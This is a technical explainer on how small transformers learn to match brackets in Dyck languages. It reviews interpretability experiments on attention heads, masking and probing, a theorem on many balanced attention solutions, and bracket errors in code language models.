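These networks, like those of Yao and colleagues, apply layer normalisation inside the feed-forward network, which is unusual. Hayakawa and Sato trained four models with 124 million parameters each to test whether this harms ordinary language modelling. On Wikipedia text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 19.17 with this arrangement, 19.11 and 19.44 with the two standard arrangements, and 21.25 without normalisation.

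They also trained transformers to generate Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 840. Positional encodings improved accuracy at the training lengths, but on longer strings accuracy fell sharply with them and only slightly without them. Removing the start token made no noticeable difference, although the token matters a great deal in the proofs.

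## Whether trained transformers form this head

A matching head, a set of tallies or some other method could give the same predictions, so high accuracy doesn't show how a network finds the right bracket type. The experiments on positional encodings and on normalisation after attention measured only predictions. To learn whether training produces a matching head, researchers have looked at where trained heads attend and altered parts of the networks to see which ones matter.

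### Where second-layer heads attend

*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* reported the first evidence, a year before the hand-built networks. Its networks had two layers with four heads each and were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. Some second-layer heads put nearly all their attention on the last unmatched open bracket, or on the start token if no bracket was open, as the matching head does.

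The researchers called a network compatible with a stack on a given string if, after every close bracket that left something on the stack, at least one of the four heads attended most to the stack top. Networks with a start token were compatible on all strings of the training lengths. Without a start token, a network for two bracket types was almost never compatible, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, where its predictions were close to perfect. It evidently predicted brackets in some other way, which didn't carry over to longer strings. At 76 to 100 symbols, it got 15% of strings entirely right, compared with 93% for the network with a start token.

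Accuracy also fell with deeper nesting, from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20 when a start token was used. The paper plots compatibility against length but not against depth, so it is unclear whether the heads failed to find the stack top in deep strings or the errors arose elsewhere.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined what the second-layer head compares. They trained networks with two layers, one head per layer and 32 coordinates per position on 200,000 strings of Dyck-(20,10). The first layer spread its attention broadly, as an averaging head does when it computes depth. The researchers projected the second layer's queries and keys onto a few main directions and found them arranged by depth. They concluded that the networks resembled the construction of Yao and colleagues, with the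 second layer using depth to find the latest unmatched bracket.

They also tested simplified versions of the head. Keeping only four dimensions of the queries and keys, the same number as in the hand-built query and key, hardly changed the network's predictions on bracket structures it had seen in training. On new structures, however, the simplified network often disagreed with the original, which was nearly perfect there. The four dimensions therefore leave out something the trained head uses.

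Another simplification, replacing softmax with hard attention, barely changed the predictions except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original network predicted the right close bracket about 75% of the time, and the hard-attention version did slightly better. Some of the errors at new depths therefore come from softmax spreading attention to other positions.

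### Cutting the link to the stack top

An attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to, but the rest of the network may not use the head's output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) therefore intervened on trained networks. Each network had two layers, one head per layer and learned positional encodings, and was trained to predict the next symbol. The networks trained on Dyck-(20,10) used 16, 32 or 64 coordinates per position, and those trained on four harder languages used 64. The main measure was accuracy on close brackets at least ten positions after their matching open brackets, which ranged from 98.2% to 100% on Dyck-(20,10).

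In the 64-coordinate networks for Dyck-(20,10), the second-layer head put between 98% and 99.7% of its attention on the stack top. Uniform attention would have put about 1.3% there. The pattern formed within the first 5,000 of 500,000 training steps.

Sharma and colleagues then masked the single link from the predicting position to the stack top. In the harder languages, this lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average. Masking a randomly chosen link lowered it by only 0.014. Subtracting each loss from the original accuracy gives the fourth column below:

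| Language | Accuracy | Attention on the stack top | Accuracy with that link masked | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 98.6% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.8% | 98.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.9% | 99.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.9% | 98.3% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without the link, the networks do about as well as random guessing among the bracket types. They apparently have no other way to identify the type of a distant partner.

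A second intervention, activation patching, copies a network's internal vectors from one run into another. The researchers changed the type of an open bracket so that the network predicted the wrong close bracket, then restored vectors from the unaltered run at the position that makes the prediction. Restoring the vector from before second-layer attention never corrected the prediction, but restoring the one from after it always did. The later success is expected, as the paper acknowledges, because everything after that step depends only on the restored vector. The earlier failure shows that the open bracket's type reaches the predicting position through second-layer attention and not before.

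The same paper also reports high attention on the stack top for "out-of-distribution" strings, including strings with depths of 8 or more after training on depths up to 4. The group sizes suggest that this split is within the 1,000 test strings used to fit and check the researchers' measuring tools. The network itself had trained on depths up to 10 and lengths up to 512, so this result doesn't conflict with the 75% accuracy that Friedman and colleagues found at depths new to the network.

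### Whether the head compares depths

The masking experiment shows that the networks need the stack top, but not how the head finds it. Sharma and colleagues looked for depth in the trained networks using probes, simple linear models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal vectors. The depth probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depths on ordinary test strings.

They then removed the directions the probe had found from the residual stream, the vector at each position that every block adds its output to. In the harder languages, accuracy didn't fall. This doesn't necessarily show that the networks don't use depth, because the probes read the output of the final layer, and the removal seems to have taken place there too, after the lookup.

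The hand-built network would pass the same test, because deleting the depth code after its matching head has returned the bracket's type leaves the type intact. The network could no longer determine whether another open bracket is legal, but the accuracy measure covers only the choice of close bracket.

The researchers also removed directions associated with "distance", which here means the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. The recency term instead depends on the number of positions between them. Removing two distance directions had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197.

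Removing probe directions from the queries and keys of the second-layer head reduced its attention to the stack top by 0.78 with 8 directions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also caused large losses. Keeping only these directions was harmful too, so the head needs other information.

This is consistent with a head that looks up brackets by depth, but it is weaker evidence than the masking result. The paper doesn't say whether the directions came from the depth probe or the distance probe. It also doesn't compare this with removing random directions from the queries and keys. In a network with 64 coordinates, removing any 32 directions might disrupt almost any head.

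A more specific test would change only the depth in a query. After position 5 of the running example `()[()]`, the depth is 1 and the stack top is the `[` at position 3. If the head searches by depth, changing the query's depth to 2 should move its attention to the `(` at position 4, the latest open bracket at that depth. Changing the positional information in the keys could similarly test for a preference for later positions.

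#### The network that used its first layer

One of the additional training runs, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached similar accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. Sharma and colleagues leave open how this model works.

That first-layer head can't find the stack top in every string, because each of its scores depends only on two positions and the symbols at them. Compare the prefixes `()(()` and `((())`. Both have `(` at positions 1 and 3 and `)` at position 5, so the head at position 5 must divide its attention between positions 1 and 3 in the same ratio. But the stack top is at position 3 in the first prefix and at position 1 in the second. To tell these cases apart, a head needs information about the symbols in between, such as depth, which an earlier layer has to supply. The unusual network must therefore have learned a different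 method.

The researchers found similar variation in a small language task, in which a network had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject despite distracting nouns. In three of four training runs, masking the second-layer link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the network also used its first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers masked the links in both layers. The task has a single subject to find and no stack, so the results are better evidence for the general method of masking links than for lookup by depth.

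### Many attention patterns solve the same task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* gives a mathematical reason to expect such variety. Its main theorem concerns two-layer networks whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer uses softmax attention, then layer normalisation without the usual small constant.

Let s(q, x) be the score that a close bracket q gives to a symbol x, and let t be a bracket type and ℓ a level, as in the counting construction. The theorem's balance condition is

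$$s(q,\text{open}_{t,\ell}) - s(q,\text{close}_{t,\ell}) = a_{t,\ell} \quad\text{for every } q .$$

The scores themselves may vary from one query to another, but within each matched pair, the difference between them must stay the same. The network can then make closed pairs cancel. If an open bracket has the value **v**, its partner gets the value −e^a **v**, and together they contribute

$$e^{s(q,\text{open})}\,\mathbf{v} - e^{s(q,\text{close})}\,e^{a}\,\mathbf{v} = 0 .$$

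After position 5 of the running example, only the `[` at position 3 and the start token are left. As with the tallies, what remains describes the whole stack. The feed-forward network uses the depth to pick out the top bracket. Layer normalisation removes the softmax denominator.

By the theorem, balance is sufficient for perfect predictions at every length if the first layer's vectors are suitably independent and the feed-forward network is large enough. It is also necessary, provided that no bracket's value becomes zero when layer normalisation subtracts the mean. The proof of necessity inserts more and more copies of one matched pair into a prefix. If the pair doesn't cancel, its contribution eventually outweighs everything else, and the output no longer depends on the stack top. The matching head with ordinary softmax fails on the string with 498 closed pairs for the same reason.

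If all the scores are equal, a is 0 and the condition holds, so uniform attention works too, as in the counting construction. Many less regular patterns also satisfy it. For example, a head could give most of its attention to brackets that closed long ago, because their contributions cancel.

#### How far the theorem applies

The theorem's setup rules out the matching head because the first layer's output contains no positions. In both `()[()` and `[](()`, the fifth symbol is a `)` with depth 1, and it follows the same two depth-1 open brackets, but in opposite orders. Without positions, the head splits its attention between those two brackets in the same ratio in both strings, even though the stack top is `[` in the first and `(` in the second. A head without positions has to use cancellation.

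Networks that use positional encodings therefore do not have to satisfy the balance condition. The paper's broader point still holds, because these networks can ignore the encodings and use any of the balanced solutions, so the encodings only add to the possible solutions.

Under a second theorem, the leftover effect of a matched pair in a nearly perfect network must shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length of the training strings. The theorem applies only if the training loss is extremely low. With two bracket types, a depth limit of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the squared error must be below a small constant times 16^(−N). The theorem also requires N to exceed 32, so the bound is below 10⁻³⁹. No ordinary training run comes near that, so evidence about trained networks has to come from experiments.

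#### Attention in different training runs

For those experiments, the researchers trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on Dyck-(2,4) strings shorter than 28 symbols. All the networks chose the right close bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns didn't look like a stack. Networks with attention fixed as uniform exceeded 99%.

The researchers measured how much the patterns differed by squaring the difference between two networks' attention weights at every pair of positions and adding the squares. They averaged these sums over networks with 40 different random starting weights. On one 16-symbol string, the average was 2.20 with an encoding proportional to position and 2.27 without an encoding. Random attention patterns gave 2.85. When the researchers supplied a first layer that output only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so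 the form of the first layer's output strongly affects what the second layer learns.

The measure includes many positions where the pattern hardly matters. The test string was `[[[[]]]](((())))`. At each of its eight open brackets, the stack top is the bracket itself, and two of the close brackets leave the stack empty. Only the other six of the 16 positions require information about an earlier bracket, so some of the variation may not affect the predictions.

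In further tests with two or three bracket types, depth limits of 4 or 8 and two or three layers, first-layer attention varied by only 0.05 to 0.23, far less than in the other layers. Second-layer attention varied by 5.1 to 9.3, more than the 3.33 for random patterns. Random patterns tend to spread attention widely, so two of them can differ less than two heads that each focus on a different position. First-layer attention was close to uniform in the three-layer networks. Training thus seems to produce an averaging first layer fairly reliably, as in the hand-built networks, while the second layer can develop in several ways.

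These networks also generalised imperfectly to strings of 400 to 500 symbols. Putting a block of matched brackets in front of a string should not change the network's predictions, so the researchers added a training penalty for any change it caused. The penalty improved generalisation and moved the networks closer to balance.

#### Patterns that mislead

An orderly attention pattern can also be irrelevant to what a network does. In another experiment from *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, a one-layer network learned to copy bracket strings with over 90% accuracy. Its head attended only to close brackets, which doesn't help it copy open ones. The residual connection can carry each symbol straight to the output, so the network doesn't need attention for this task.

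*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines networks that might check nesting or only whether the numbers of open and close brackets are equal. Some heads at the end of the string attend mainly to positions where close brackets outnumber open ones, or mainly to the other positions. The presence of these heads predicts that a network will apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, even in networks where the heads don't carry out the check. They are more like the last layer of the three-layer recogniser, which collects errors, than like a matching head.

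### Telling a lookup from a tally

The results on multiple solutions don't rule out understanding a particular trained network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* criticises conclusions drawn from one component in isolation, but says that work on whole circuits remains possible. Interventions like those of Sharma and colleagues partly answer this criticism, because they test whether the network depends on a pattern.

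However, masking the link to the stack top would also break a network that counts brackets. After position 5 of the running example, masking the `[` at position 3 reduces the square balance at level 1 from 1 to 0, so the network loses the type. Masking a random link usually does less harm, since most brackets belong to other levels or types. A network that counts and one that finds the stack top could therefore both give roughly the results that the masking experiment found, so the experiment alone is not enough to tell them apart.

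Keeping only one attention link better distinguishes a matching head from a tally. A network with a matching head still works if its second layer attends only to the stack top, but a tally with equal weights fails because no position scores highest and closed pairs cancel only when all positions are included. The hard-attention test by Friedman and colleagues comes close to this, and their networks kept working. In the later experiment, 98% of attention went to the stack top, which also favors a matching head. These results are good evidence that some small transformers learn to look up the stack top, although the evidence that they do it by comparing depths is less direct.

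The training languages may explain why other networks don't form this head. Keeping a tally for every bracket type and level takes only 8 balances for Dyck-(2,4), which fits easily into the 50 coordinates of the networks with varied patterns. Dyck-(40,18) would take 720 balances, but the networks that learned it had 64 coordinates, and a lookup is much more compact. This is a conjecture, because a denser code for the tallies might fit, and the lower bound for counting programs is just 23 counts for Dyck-(40,18). One could test it by training networks of the same width on languages with increasing numbers of bracket types and checking when the lookup appears.

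### Brackets and quotation marks in language models

Networks trained on code also have to close brackets and quotation marks, but most of the code tasks researchers have analysed don't require a full matching head.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it easier to trace how a network performs a task. To check a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at average values and measured whether the network could still do the task.

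One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The first feed-forward network computes two numbers for each opening mark. The first is positive for both kinds, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

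Like the matching head, this circuit separates finding the mark from reading its type. The key serves as the openness bit, and the value carries the type. But the query is constant, and the circuit uses neither depth nor recency, so two opening marks in the same context would get the same score even if the first string had already ended. The circuit works for this task because there is only one relevant mark to find.

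In another task, the network had to decide whether a Python list should end with one square bracket or two. An attention head in the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, and a later head activates only if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The averaging corresponds to the counting layer, but it doesn't subtract close brackets as the hand-built counter does, and the circuit has no lookup.

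The circuit also never cancels the division by the context length. Two open brackets among 20 tokens (the words or symbols a model processes) give the same average as one among 10. Gao and colleagues used this to predict failures. When they made a nested list very long, the average fell and the network closed it with a single bracket. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, and the network closed a flat list with two brackets. Ordinary dense transformers of similar ability also failed on long lists. The two-layer construction avoids this weakness because its first layer cancels the division.

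#### Errors with round brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ordinary pretrained language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, all far weaker than current models. The models had to complete short lines of Python such as `print(str(str(245` with one to four closing round brackets. Each number of brackets had its own token, so a model had to choose the right number in a single step. The task depends on nesting depth but not on bracket type.

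All seven models were at least 99% accurate with one or two brackets. With four brackets, the GPT-2 models all scored 0%, Llama 2 scored 1%, Pythia 83% and CodeLlama 87%. To find the cause, Rai and colleagues measured the direct effect of each attention head and feed-forward unit on the output to see which answer it favoured. Many components favoured some number of brackets, and most were accurate for only one of the four tasks. The models made errors when unreliable components outweighed reliable ones.

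A single head in CodeLlama was nearly 100% accurate on all four tasks, better than the whole model. It attended mainly to the name of the first function, `print`, not to a bracket. A head in GPT-2 XL, which was accurate with up to three brackets, attended mainly to an unclosed open bracket. That looks more like a matching head, but because every open bracket in these prompts was unclosed, they can't distinguish a head that finds unmatched brackets from one that finds any open bracket. Adding a closed pair, as in `print(str(24) + str(5`, would help distinguish them.

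The researchers corrected most of the errors by amplifying the outputs of reliable heads. In GPT-2 XL, multiplying the outputs of ten heads by at most 2 raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. The model already contained the necessary information, spread over several heads. These models combine many partial and sometimes conflicting signals, whereas in the two-layer construction one head supplies the answer with no competing signals.
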